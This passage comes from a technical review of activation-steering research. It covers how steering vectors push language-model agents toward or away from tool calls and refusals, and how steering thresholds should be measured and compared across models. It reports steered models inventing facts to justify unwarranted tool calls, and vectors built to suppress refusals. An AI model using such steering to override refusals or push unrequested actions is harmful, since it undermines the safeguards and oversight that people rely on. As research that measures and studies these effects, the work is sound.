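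The recurrent layers may not be needed to explain the result. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models, all conventional transformers, for a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, even on the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. They leave open whether the effect persists through an altered internal state or because the first few words influence the rest.

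A model computes its first output token from its state at the last position of the prompt, so generation-only steering begins too late to change that token. If that token determines whether the agent calls a tool, the steering cannot affect that choice. It could still affect which tool the agent names, because the name comes later.

The steering may also have been too weak. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the maximum steering factor used at each set of token positions, chosen with regard to the point where output becomes corrupted. For a Gemma model, the maximum was 3 for all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 50 for output tokens alone. Yap tested steering during generation only, at coefficients of 1 and 2, and the share of runs without a call stayed at 38%, so there was no sign that the agent was near its limit. Testing coefficients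 up to 20 or more would be fairer.

Zhu and Zhu derive a rule for trading positions against strength. It applies to the output of a single attention head and holds only approximately:

strength at one position = strength at each of many positions × (total attention to all of them / attention to the one)

If a later token attends equally to ten positions, steering only one of them requires a push ten times as strong as the push needed at each position when all ten are steered, so the threshold is correspondingly higher.

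Yap's own results suggest that steering during generation matters when the prompt is steered as well, even if most of the decision forms in the prompt phase. At a coefficient of 2, steering both phases produced almost twice as many proactive calls as steering the prompt alone. At 3 the gap was wider. When Yap steered only the prompt, 72% of runs contained no call, compared with 36% when Yap steered both phases. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the added steering during generation must have kept many runs from ending without a call.

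### A vector that predicts risk-taking but does not produce it

The risk and tool-use vectors are useful to compare because Yap built both from the same autoencoder at the same layer. Their probes were also about equally accurate, accounting for 79.5% and 79.2% of the variance in the labels of held-out prompts. The tool-use vector made the agent act more. The risk vector stopped the agent from asking the user questions but did not clearly make it act more. Yap reports the risk vector's best effect on proactive calls as 0.00 in one table and its effect at a coefficient of 2 as 0.26 in another, but with 50 runs neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

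Yap calls the risk direction "causally inert" and concludes that it accompanies bold or cautious behaviour without causing it. That is too strong, because steering with the vector eliminated every question to the user. The probe also learned to predict which kind of prompt the model had received, not what the agent then did, so, like the probe in *ASA*, it may get some of its accuracy from recognising the wording.

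There is also a general reason why accurate probes can make poor steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions given by

direction ∝ (spread within the groups + λ × identity matrix)⁻¹ × difference of means

The spread is a covariance matrix, which measures how much the examples in each group vary along every direction. When λ is small, the formula gives little weight to directions along which examples in the same group vary a lot, which helps a probe separate the groups. When λ is very large, the formula gives the plain difference of means. In three models, including Qwen3.5-9B, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment used a small λ, while the best steering vectors used a larger one.

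They compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so no direction could appear more effective just by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment it did about as well. The gap between how well a probe predicts a concept and how well it steers the model therefore varies with the concept, and researchers have to measure it for each one.

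A ridge regression on two labels gives a direction from the same family, with its penalty acting as λ. Yap chose the penalty that best predicted held-out labels, which favours the probing end of the range. Yap's regression used autoencoder features instead of the residual stream, so the result may not carry over exactly. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) found a similar gap for features in *Decodability is Not Causality*. The features most closely aligned with a truthfulness probe are not necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers.

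Yap did not compare the vectors with plain difference-of-means vectors, and lists this as a limitation. This matters for thresholds because a vector that detects a trait well but steers it weakly would make the agent seem less ready to act than it is. The persistence and risk vectors might have produced more action if Yap had built them from the difference of means, or the agent might have had no such tendency to strengthen. Running the same 50 scenarios with both kinds of vector, and with several random ones, would help show which explanation is right.

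## Models that reason before they act

Many current agents write out their reasoning before they call a tool. The first output token therefore begins the reasoning, whatever the agent does next, and the call may come hundreds of tokens later. The threshold may depend on whether a researcher applies steering to the prompt, during the reasoning or at the point where the reasoning ends. Steering on the prompt should be enough to change the action if the agent has settled on it before it starts to reason, but if the agent decides as it reasons, the reasoning could undo the effect.

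### Reading the decision before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (April 2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on requests from two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. The BFCL requests included some that a listed tool could satisfy and some that no listed tool could. The researchers trained probes on the residual stream at several points to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Accuracy dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was nearly perfect by the end. The early and final probes agreed on more than 80% of requests.

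As with the probe in *ASA*, some of this accuracy may come from recognising the kind of request. In When2Call, the list of tools can be empty, which rules out a valid call. The two kinds of BFCL request come from separate collections. One check is how well a classifier predicts the decision from the text alone.

*Why2Speak* (2026) tests whether a probe predicts a model's decision to intervene better than the text does. When the model answered without reasoning, the probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the text. When the model reasoned first, the probe did little better than the text for most of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end. This model's decision seems to form during the reasoning, so early commitment is not a general rule.

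In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five models that had no special training in reasoning on yes-or-no questions. On questions about anachronisms, before the models had done any reasoning, probes predicted their final answers with an AUC of at least 0.988. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its previously correct answers. The models seem to lean strongly toward an answer before they reason, but later text can still override that leaning.

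### Steering the decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues then built a difference-of-means vector from the states just before the reasoning began, and added it to the prompt and to everything the model wrote. For each direction they used 100 held-out requests on which the unsteered model had done the opposite:

| Model and benchmark | Coefficients, + or − | Calls started | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
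| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 16% / 38% / 62% | 10% / 26% / 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 4 / 8 / 12 | 11% / 32% / 53% | 6% / 12% / 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 3% / 13% / 21% | 10% / 9% / 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 10 / 20 / 30 | 29% / 52% / 79% | 9% / 27% / 58% |

Half of Qwen3-4B's refusals to call a tool become calls at an interpolated steering coefficient of about 10 on When2Call and 11.4 on BFCL. These thresholds cover only requests where the model would not otherwise make a call, so they are higher than thresholds for the whole benchmark would be. GLM-Z1-9B has no threshold on When2Call in the tested range, and steering it more strongly against calling stopped hardly any additional calls.

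These coefficients look very large beside the coefficient of 1 that flipped every decision in the paired-prompt study by Gong and colleagues. Under the formula that Esakkiraja and colleagues give, a coefficient of 12 would add twelve times the average gap between refraining and acting. But they attribute the larger coefficients for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL to the size of its activations, which suggests they may have scaled the vector to a fixed length instead. Their coefficients can't be clearly interpreted without the vector's length.

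As a control, the researchers steered with a true-or-false vector from another task, and no decision flipped. This is evidence against disturbance as the cause of the flips seen in the main experiment, although the control tested only one direction.

Qwen3-4B can also answer without reasoning, and steering then had less effect. At a strength of 12, the vector started calls on 29% of When2Call requests without reasoning, compared with 62% with it, and stopped calls on 18%, compared with 49%. If the model fixed its decision before reasoning, then reasoning should not make that decision easier to change. One explanation is that the vector acts on every reasoning token, so the model builds on text that the vector has already altered. Another is that a vector taken from the model in reasoning mode fits the non-reasoning mode less well.

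### Reasoning that justifies the push or resists it

Steering usually lengthened the reasoning. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens before and after steering, at the highest dose:

| Model, benchmark and push | Decision flipped | Decision unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, towards calling | 420 → 735 | 158 → 156 |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, away from calling | 537 → 741 | 208 → 477 |
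| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, towards | 431 → 598 | 307 → 305 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, away | 442 → 791 | 266 → 474 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, towards | 542 → 568 | 261 → 365 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call, away | 1,062 → 1,606 | 678 → 645 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, towards | 716 → 959 | 709 → 819 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL, away | 623 → 1,262 | 259 → 565 |

In all eight rows, the model had reasoned longer before any steering on the requests that flipped, though in one row the difference was tiny. If models reason longer about close decisions, this supports the idea that steering flips the requests nearest the boundary first. But longer reasoning also gives the vector more tokens to act on, and separating the two explanations would require a test that steers only the prompt.

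To see how the reasoning changed, Esakkiraja and colleagues used two other language models as judges to sort each steered response into one of six categories. The judges agreed on 62 to 93 of the 100 responses in each setting. Across both steered models and both benchmarks, they agreed on the category for 161 responses in which steering had flipped the decision towards a tool call. In 108 of these, the reasoning included an invented fact, default value or user preference that supported the call. In another 48, the reasoning mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the unsteered response was that it couldn't play music, but the steered reasoning concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

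Flips away from a call, by contrast, rarely involved invented support, which appeared in only 4 of the 88 cases on which the judges agreed. Most of the others showed hesitation, with 29 cases of drawn-out deliberation and 32 in which the reasoning changed direction. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered Qwen3-4B deliberated over whether the tool also needed the name of the state, and finally asked for more details.

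Differences in the requests probably explain much of the contrast. The researchers steered the model towards calling a tool on requests where it had refrained, often because no tool fitted or a detail was missing. It is hard to argue for a call in such cases without inventing something or ignoring an obstacle, whereas an argument against a call can nearly always find some reason to hesitate. The judges also knew which response the researchers had steered and in which direction, which may have influenced their verdicts.

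When a steered model invents support for its decision, the steering may have changed either the decision or the reasoning that led to it. Steering every reasoning token could make the model misread the request and then make a call based on that misreading. Cox and colleagues found some cases that this does not explain, in which steered models stated correct facts and then gave an answer that did not follow from them. But they too had steered every output token, including the final answer, so the vector may have directly made that answer more likely. They suggest stopping the steering before the answer begins.

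Steering may also fail in models trained extensively to reason. Cox and colleagues tried it on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, and neither their vector nor an unrelated one of equal length changed many answers. But in the August sweep, a coefficient of 2 raised the same model's tool-call rate to 100%. The two experiments used different tasks and vectors, but their results may differ partly because Chen and colleagues bypassed the reasoning in models that reason first.

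Reasoning also gives a model a chance to correct itself before it acts. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers steered five models towards irrelevant topics. Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer and improved it in 3.8% of steered runs, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. The restarts seem to be mainly a reaction to the off-topic text. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of a derailed answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering. Telling the model to get back on track if its answer went off-topic raised the share of steered answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%.

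None of these five models was a reasoning model, and none had to decide whether to make a tool call. If the result also holds for reasoning models that make such decisions, telling an agent to check its reasoning could raise its steering threshold without making it less ready to act when unsteered.

### Steering at the headings

A more precise method is to steer only where the model chooses its next step. Chen and colleagues did this in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, published in July 2026, a month before their sweep. They told five ordinary instruction-tuned models to begin every step with a heading: Reasoning, Final Response or the name of a tool (Code, Search or AskUser). Each heading starts with "###", and the word after it determines what the model does next.

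For each tool, they averaged the state at the markers of reasoning headings and subtracted the average at the markers of that tool's headings. GPT-4o had written the example texts for this. The resulting vector points away from the tool, so adding it should suppress calls. The researchers added it once, with a coefficient of 1, at each new marker. In a separate test they ablated its direction. The table shows the average number of tool calls per task, unsteered, with the vector added and with its direction removed:

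| Model | Mathematics | Current information | Vague requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.90 / 0.56 / 4.82 | 1.67 / 1.12 / 2.92 | 3.80 / 2.34 / 4.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.93 / 0.35 / 2.25 | 2.05 / 1.50 / 3.87 | 3.77 / 1.32 / 4.20 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 2.35 / 0.52 / 2.66 | 1.19 / 1.20 / 1.87 | 1.80 / 1.64 / 3.05 |
| Mistral-Small | 1.55 / 0.13 / 2.21 | 1.73 / 1.48 / 3.20 | 2.52 / 1.81 / 3.62 |
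| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.53 / 0.82 / 4.31 | 2.08 / 1.90 / 2.99 | 2.71 / 2.47 / 3.59 |

Adding the vector reduced tool calls in 14 of the 15 cases, and removing its direction increased them in all 15. The experiment gives no threshold because it tested only one steering strength and reported counts instead of rates. It does show that steering at a few chosen tokens can control tool use throughout a task.

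Chen and colleagues think suppression does more harm where the model needs the tool. Accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points on questions about current information, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 in mathematics. But Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points on current information even though it searched just as often, and removing the direction led to more searches, yet accuracy still fell by 9 to 15 points across the five models. Much of the loss therefore probably comes from the intervention itself.

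The vector does more than suppress the word "Code". In Llama-3.1-8B, it still removed 70% of calls when the researchers renamed the heading to "Action_B", and 64% when the model wrote its steps in JSON instead of under headings. A vector made from the JSON texts removed only 15.5% of calls when the model used the headings. A threshold for this kind of steering would therefore depend on the format the scaffold imposes.

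The vector's geometry is less clear than its effect on behaviour. The states before tool calls form two broad clumps, with some states on the reasoning side, while the states before reasoning steps lie close to zero. If the vector marked a simple scale from reasoning to tool use, all the states before tool calls should lie on the tool side. Ablating the vector also raised the call rate, although removing a component that points towards tool use should lower it. The researchers do not explain this result, and note that each steered step alters the later ones. Ablation also raised call rates in their August experiments, where the size and sign of the push depended on the model's usual position along the steering direction, so ablation cannot replace steering by a measured amount.

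### One direction for every tool, or several

In July, Chen and colleagues concluded that different tools have largely distinct internal signatures. The cosine similarities between the Code, Search and AskUser vectors ranged from 0.32 to 0.64. The researchers also selected the 10% of dimensions with the largest values in each vector. Of the dimensions selected for at least one of the three tools, only 4% to 7% were selected for all three. In August, they found that one vector steered six tools they had left out when building it.

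The July overlap is small but above the 0.4% or so expected from unrelated selections, so the tools have something in common. Part of the overlap comes from the method, because all three vectors contain the same kind of average, taken from the reasoning headings. If the averages for reasoning, Code and Search differed from a common centre by equal amounts in unrelated directions, the Code and Search vectors would still have a similarity of 0.5. The measured similarities fall on both sides of 0.5, so they are weak evidence for or against a shared signal for tool use.

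The two studies also steered different choices. In the August study, the models chose between calling a tool and answering, and every tool call opened with the same token. At a heading in the July study, the next word both started the call and named the tool, so a vector taken there mixes the decision to act with the choice of tool. The August vector also came from a mixture of questions, so the parts specific to one tool would tend to average out. Chen and colleagues describe the August vector as a shared component alongside parts specific to each tool and scaffold, which fits both sets of results.

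Neither study shows how large the shared part is. The July experiments never applied the Code vector to searches. The August test on new tools only steered the models away from calling tools, at a coefficient of −2, so it doesn't show that one vector can start all six kinds of call equally well. Averaging the markers of all the tool headings into one vector and testing it on each tool in both directions would connect the two studies.

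### Choosing the position and reporting the sweep

Bypassing the reasoning makes the model decide at the first token again, but the threshold then applies to how the model would act without reasoning. Qwen3-4B's flip rates show how differently a model can act when it reasons.

Another drawback of steering only after the model has reasoned is that the threshold can mostly measure how certain the model is when it finishes reasoning. The agent's propensity is how often that reasoning favors the call. Suppose the reasoning always ends with log-odds of either +10 or −10 for the call, and one agent reaches +10 in 10% of runs and another in 40%. Without steering, the second agent calls the tool four times as often, but with a sensitivity of 2 their thresholds are close, at 4.9 and 4.2.

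Steering only the prompt lets the model return to its usual behavior as it reasons, so the threshold measures how strong an initial leaning must be to still affect the action after the reasoning. This is the closest measure of an agent's readiness to act in ordinary use. Results from Yap's agent suggest that steering the prompt can work, though it weakened the tendency to ask questions more reliably than it produced action. Steering the reasoning as well may be necessary to get any effect, but the threshold then also depends on how long the model reasons.

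A report of a sweep on a reasoning model should therefore state which tokens the researcher steered and whether the model reasoned. For each dose, it should also give how often the reasoning supports the induced action, how often the model reasons its way out of the action, and how often the action contradicts the reasoning. Judges should not know which responses were steered, and they should also rate pairs of unsteered responses to show how often a model invents support for its calls without steering. If most of the calls at the threshold rest on invented facts, as with the volume set to 100, the sweep may have measured how much steering it takes to make the model misread a request.

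## Comparing thresholds across models

Two models that both act in half their runs at a coefficient of 2 may have been steered by different amounts, because each has its own steering vector and residual stream. Comparing their thresholds requires a unit of steering strength that means the same thing in both models, and there are several candidates.

### The coefficient and the length of the push

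The raw coefficient holds fixed only the multiple of the researcher's own vector. This can mislead even within one model, since Yap's deference vector, for example, is more than twice as long as the autonomy vector. A simple remedy is to report the length of what the researcher adds:

length of push = |coefficient| × length of vector

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, scaled every vector to length one, so the size of a coefficient is the length of the push. They used vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge to make two models agree less often with the user's stated opinion. They tested pushes of 500 to 5,000 in each direction on Gemma 2 27B, but only 50 to 500 on Qwen 3 32B, because Qwen's activations are smaller at the steered layer. A push of 500, the weakest tested on Gemma, made Qwen's output loop repetitively with one of the role vectors.

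A model's width also affects the comparison. If the numbers in the stream have a typical size of 1, a stream of 4,096 numbers has a length of 64 (the square root of 4,096), and one of 16,384 numbers has a length of 128. A push of a given length, spread evenly across the stream, changes each number half as much in the wider model.

### Length relative to the stream

The next candidate divides by the size of the stream itself:

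relative push = length of push / length of residual stream

Thresholds are measured in this unit because a model rescales its stream to a standard size before computing the output, so the effect of a push should depend on its size relative to the stream.

Pinto tested this correction with vectors that push a model towards or away from refusing requests. Before the test, Pinto registered that the corrected midpoints would count as comparable if the largest was at most 10 times the smallest. The six midpoints were all measured in chat and come from five models, because Qwen2.5-7B was measured in both directions.

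| Largest midpoint divided by smallest | Uncorrected | Divided by stream length |
|---|---|---|
| All six midpoints | 479 | 21.7 |
| Without Gemma-3-12B | 6.8 | 2.68 |

The correction removes most of the raw spread, but not enough to meet the limit. Without Gemma, the corrected midpoints meet the limit, but so do the uncorrected ones, so this is weak evidence that the correction works. On a logarithmic scale, the correction removes about half of the spread in both rows. Gemma's corrected midpoint still differs from its nearest neighbour by a factor of about 8. Noise in measuring the length of Gemma's stream doesn't explain this gap, since the length varied by only about 5% across 200 prompts. The gap may remain because the length includes large components of the stream that are unrelated to refusal.

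A narrow spread would not prove that the unit is right either. If some models are closer to refusing than others, their thresholds should differ when measured in the correct unit. A unit that made all thresholds equal would be useless as a score.

Comparing one model in chat and in an agent scaffold is an easier test, because the vector, layer and width stay the same. In all five comparisons that Pinto checked, the norm of the residual stream was 9% to 14% smaller in the agent. If the size of the push relative to that norm determined the midpoint, every agent's midpoint should have been lower by about the same percentage. Instead, Llama-3.1-8B's midpoint was 21% higher in the agent, and Qwen2.5-7B's midpoint for starting refusals was 37% lower.

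Pinto then allowed for the stream's starting direction. Let g be the relative push and k the cosine similarity between the unsteered stream and the steering vector. After steering, the cosine is

(k + g) / √(1 + 2kg + g²)

If a model changes its behaviour at a fixed cosine, this formula predicts how far the midpoint moves between chat and agent. For Llama-3.1-8B, it predicted that the agent midpoint would be 40% lower than the chat midpoint, but it was actually higher. The formula failed in three of the five comparisons. If relative length cannot explain differences within one model, there is little reason to trust it alone for comparing different models.

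### The model's own spread and gap

A researcher can instead measure how much the stream's projection onto the vector normally varies from request to request. The dose then becomes

push in standard deviations = length of push / standard deviation of the projections

Measuring the push in standard deviations across requests holds its size fixed relative to ordinary differences between requests. Chen and colleagues used this scale for clamping. But the standard deviation depends on which requests are in the sample. If they are nearly identical, the standard deviation is small and the same push looks large.

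The gap between acting and refraining gives another scale, the one that Gong and colleagues used:

push in gaps = length of push / distance between the act and refrain means

When the vector is the plain difference of the two means, this equals the coefficient. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a formula that places any single request on such a scale:

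position = 2 × (stream − midpoint of the two means) · vector / (length of vector)²

The dot stands for the dot product. The average refraining request is at −1 and the average acting request is at +1, so a coefficient of 0.3 moves a request by 0.6. Zero is halfway between the means, but the model's decision boundary may be elsewhere. The rough estimate from Gong and colleagues' experiments puts the boundary a quarter of the way from refraining to acting, at −0.5.

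The gap fails as a common unit when the contrasts differ, as they did between some of Gong and colleagues' models. It also ignores how much the two groups overlap. Braun measures the overlap with the discriminability index, which divides the distance between the two group means by the typical standard deviation within the groups. It converts one unit into the other:

threshold in standard deviations = threshold in gaps × discriminability index

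A threshold of 0.3 gaps equals 0.6 standard deviations for a model with an index of 2, and 1.8 for a model with an index of 6. Two models can therefore be equally close to acting when the threshold is measured in gaps, but differ threefold when it is measured in standard deviations.

Whether separation predicts the effect of steering depends on how researchers measure both. Across 36 sets of questions on Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun found that a higher index, which is the separation divided by the spread, went with larger and more reliable effects. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relation between the raw separation of examples and a judge's trait scores for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B (a correlation of −0.045). The results need not conflict, because Braun adjusted for spread and measured changes in logits instead of judging full responses. They suggest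 that a large raw separation alone is a poor guide to how well a vector steers.

The number of examples affects the unit as well. For a vegan persona, vectors that Bas and Novak built from few examples worked best at low coefficients, while vectors from larger sets kept improving at higher ones. The raw difference between positive and negative examples also shrank as the sets grew. Sampling noise would produce this pattern. With independent pairs, the expected squared length of an estimated vector is

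squared length of the true gap + total variance of the pair differences / number of pairs

The second term makes the vector longer, mostly in irrelevant directions. If one model's vector comes from 20 pairs and another's from 300, the first contains more noise, so the two coefficients measure different mixtures of steering and disturbance.

### Displacement at a later layer

Two models may receive equal pushes and transmit them differently, since later layers can amplify a push or cancel part of it. The researcher can measure what arrives:

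delivered push = (steered stream − unsteered stream, both at a later layer) · direction of interest at that layer

Pinto compared the displacement per unit of coefficient in chat and in the agent. In Llama-3.1-8B, each unit produced 19.3% more displacement in the agent. The agent's midpoint was 5.85 and the chat midpoint was 4.84, a difference of 1.01. Converting the agent's midpoint to the chat coefficient that would produce the same displacement raises it to about 6.98 and the difference to 2.14. In Qwen2.5-7B, with the vector that suppresses refusals, displacement per unit differed by only 2.5%. Pinto measured displacement at a single coefficient in each of three comparisons, so the correction assumes that displacement stays proportional to the coefficient at other values.

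The later layer is hard to choose. A layer soon after the push adds little information, and one near the output already contains the model's response. At the output itself, the displacement is the change in log-odds, so the threshold is the distance from the baseline log-odds to zero and measures only the baseline. Layers in between mix the size of the push with the model's response to it, and there is no rule for deciding which layer in a 36-layer model matches layer 40 of a 64-layer one.

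### Random vectors as a yardstick

The last candidate compares the vector's effect with what random vectors of the same length do:

relative effect = (shift with the vector − mean shift with random vectors) / standard deviation of the random shifts

The shifts are changes in log-odds. Their mean and standard deviation define a band at each dose, and the dose at which the steering curve leaves that band is a kind of threshold. Using this unit controls for the model's general sensitivity to disturbance.

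Kelkar and colleagues compared role vectors with ten random vectors per model. On Gemma, at a push of 2,000, the random vectors lowered the log-odds of agreeing with the user by an average of 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The three role vectors that encourage criticism lowered them by 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations more than that average. On Qwen, at a push of 200, the random vectors lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the same roles lowered them by 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more. Steering therefore had a larger effect on Qwen in log-odds but a larger effect on Gemma relative to random vectors, so the ranking of the two models depends on the unit.

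Random vectors lowered Qwen's agreement at a coefficient of −200 too, by an average of 1.10. A random vector and its opposite are equally arbitrary, so the drop must come from disturbance rather than from the vectors' direction. Qwen agreed with the user on 84% of questions before steering, compared with about 60% for Gemma. If disturbance weakens a model's existing preference, Qwen's agreement had further to fall, and the band reflects its baseline as well as its fragility.

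This can produce a false threshold in tests with two answers. A model too damaged to read the question gives each answer about half the time, which is the rate that defines the threshold. Kelkar and colleagues flagged a condition as degraded when its rate collapsed to about 50% and its log-odds approached the random average.

Width also distorts this unit. A random vector's component along any fixed direction is typically its length divided by the square root of the width, which is 2.0% of the length in a stream of 2,560 numbers and 1.6% in one of 4,096. Random vectors therefore have a smaller component along the relevant direction in a wider model, which can make the real vector look stronger by comparison. The band is also uncertain. If the shifts are normally distributed, the estimated standard deviation has an error of about 24% with ten random vectors and about 35% with five.

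Researchers also have to decide how to use the band. Pinto used random vectors to judge which curves to trust and did not subtract their effect from the curves. When Pinto tried subtracting the average random effect, the agent's midpoint for suppressing refusals in OLMo-2-7B moved from 5.5 units below the chat midpoint to 8.3 below. Subtracting the largest of the five random effects left no measurable midpoint. The largest of several noisy effects overstates what a typical random vector does, so it is useful as a cautious test of whether an effect exists, but subtracting it overcorrects.

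### An invented example

Two invented models, C and D, have steering vectors built as differences of means. C's vector has a length of 10, its stream has a length of 40, and its projections have a standard deviation of 4 across requests where it refrains from acting. For D, these figures are 30, 200 and 6. C reaches its threshold at a coefficient of 0.6 and D at 0.4.

| Unit | Model C | Model D | Lower threshold |
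|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, or share of the gap | 0.6 | 0.4 | D |
| Length of push | 6 | 12 | C |
| Share of the stream's length | 15% | 6% | D |
| Standard deviations | 1.5 | 2.0 | C |

The models swap places with every row. Nothing about them has changed, so the thresholds alone cannot show which is readier to act.

If the log-odds of acting rise linearly with the steering coefficient, we can use each model's threshold and sensitivity to calculate how often it acts without steering. Suppose C's log-odds rise by 5 per unit of coefficient and D's by 12.5. Multiplying threshold by sensitivity gives 3 for C (0.6 × 5) and 5 for D (0.4 × 12.5), so their baseline log-odds are −3 and −5. Without steering, C acts in 4.7% of runs and D in 0.7%. Changing the unit doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the threshold and divides the sensitivity by the same factor. Measured by length,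 C has a threshold of 6 and a sensitivity of 0.5, and the product is still 3.

If a paper reports each model's threshold and sensitivity in the same unit, readers can use the two together to rank the models, and the ranking does not depend on the unit. It still assumes that a model's response to steering follows a straight line.

### Slopes as an alternative score

Some researchers score steering by its slope and report no threshold. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) introduced the version that later work adopted. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about traits such as short-sightedness about rewards. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer. They averaged this difference across questions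 at each of seven coefficients, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line whose slope is the steerability score.

On that grid, the formula for the slope is short, because the squares of the seven coefficients add up to 7:

steerability = sum of (coefficient × mean logit difference) / 7

The unsteered result has a coefficient of zero, so it does not affect the slope. Two models with the same slope could act in 1% and 60% of unsteered runs. The slope measures sensitivity, or how strongly a model responds to steering, but it does not measure readiness. It is therefore better used alongside the threshold than in place of it.

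The score depends mostly on the outermost doses. The difference between the results at +1.5 and −1.5 carries 64% of the weight, while the difference between those at +0.5 and −0.5 carries 7%. If a curve flattens or reverses near its ends, that mostly determines the slope. Pinto reports that Tan and colleagues found much the same trends when they repeated the analysis with other ranges of coefficients, so this was probably a small problem in their data. It would be a larger problem for curves that peak early and then fade, as most of Bas and Novak's did.

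Slopes also have the units problem, because each is measured per multiple of a vector whose length varies. Braun, who used the same score and grid, observed that the datasets with the highest slopes also had the largest differences between paired activations. These datasets may seem more steerable partly because their vectors are longer, and dividing each slope by the vector's length would show how much of the difference is due to length.

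Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, because the same datasets tended to steer well in both models. This somewhat supports giving different models the same tasks. But the finding is about how the datasets rank within each model, and that ranking would be the same even if one model responded twice as strongly as the other on every dataset.

Most important for thresholds, they found that steering moved almost half of the questions the wrong way in several datasets. In Braun's experiments this happened for about a third of questions overall, and for between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. Suppose an agent starts below 50% on every task and a third of the tasks can never flip. The curve then levels off at 67%, and it reaches 50% only when three quarters of the remaining tasks have flipped. If only a tenth of a second agent's tasks can never flip,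 56% of the rest is enough. The first agent would have a higher threshold even if the tasks that do flip had the same flipping points in both.

### Ratios within one model

Dividing one threshold by another from the same model cancels the unit, so Pinto divides the agent threshold by the chat threshold. In raw units, Gemma-3-12B's agent midpoint was 886 below its chat midpoint, and Qwen2.5-7B's agent midpoint for starting refusals was 12.4 below its chat midpoint. As ratios, the agent needed 62% of the chat dose in Gemma and 63% in Qwen, so the seventyfold difference between the raw gaps was almost entirely a difference of scale.

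A researcher could apply the same idea to two actions, using one vector and one layer. They would divide an agent's threshold for sending an unrequested e-mail by its threshold for an unrequested web search, then compare this ratio across models. If the vector raises the log-odds of both actions equally, the ratio equals the ratio of their baselines. It measures the agent's reluctance to send e-mail relative to its reluctance to search, not its general readiness to act. Both thresholds must also be well above zero, because the ratio becomes extremely large when the search threshold is close to zero.

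### What the existing sweeps have in common

The sweeps differ in almost every respect that affects a threshold:

| Study | Contrast behind the vector | Layer | Unit of dose | Grid | Controls | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, August | Questions most and least likely to prompt a call | 22 in Qwen3-4B, 35 in Gemma-4-E4B | Multiple of the difference | Seven doses, −2 to +3 | Malformed and degenerate outputs counted | Rises |
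| Gong and colleagues | Action and analysis verbs | 24 to 35, by model | Act–refrain gap | 1 and 1.5 | Random vectors | Too few doses to tell |
| Yap | Strong and weak trait prompts, through a probe | Varies by trait | Multiple of the probe vector | Up to five doses, 1 to 10 | No random vector | Three different shapes |
| *ASA* | Tool needed or not | 18 | Mixture of vectors of length one | 2, 3 and 4 | Random vector | Flat near 35% |
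| Pinto | Refusing and complying | One per model | Each model's own scale | At least five doses over a fourfold range | At least five random vectors | S-shaped, with one reversal |
| Kelkar and colleagues | Playing a role and the default assistant | 22 of 46, 32 of 64 | Length | Four doses each way, over a tenfold range | Ten random vectors | Reverses in places |
| Tan and colleagues | Answers that do and don't show a trait | 13 in Llama, 21 in Qwen | Multiple of the difference | Seven doses, −1.5 to 1.5 | Answer labels shuffled | Straight line fitted |
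| Bas and Novak | Prompts for and against a trait | 15 | Multiple of the difference | 1 to 20 | Coherence and relevance scored | Mostly rises, then falls |

These studies all derive a vector from a contrast and add it at a chosen layer, but they differ even in which tokens they steer. Tan and colleagues steered only the last token, while Kelkar and colleagues steered every token. Thresholds from different rows therefore cannot be compared.

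Some of the variation in the last column may come from the grids of steering strengths that the studies tested. A sweep that stops at 1.5 cannot show a decline that begins at 4, so a rising curve in one study and an inverted U in another may be parts of the same shape. Only Pinto's grids were designed to locate a midpoint.

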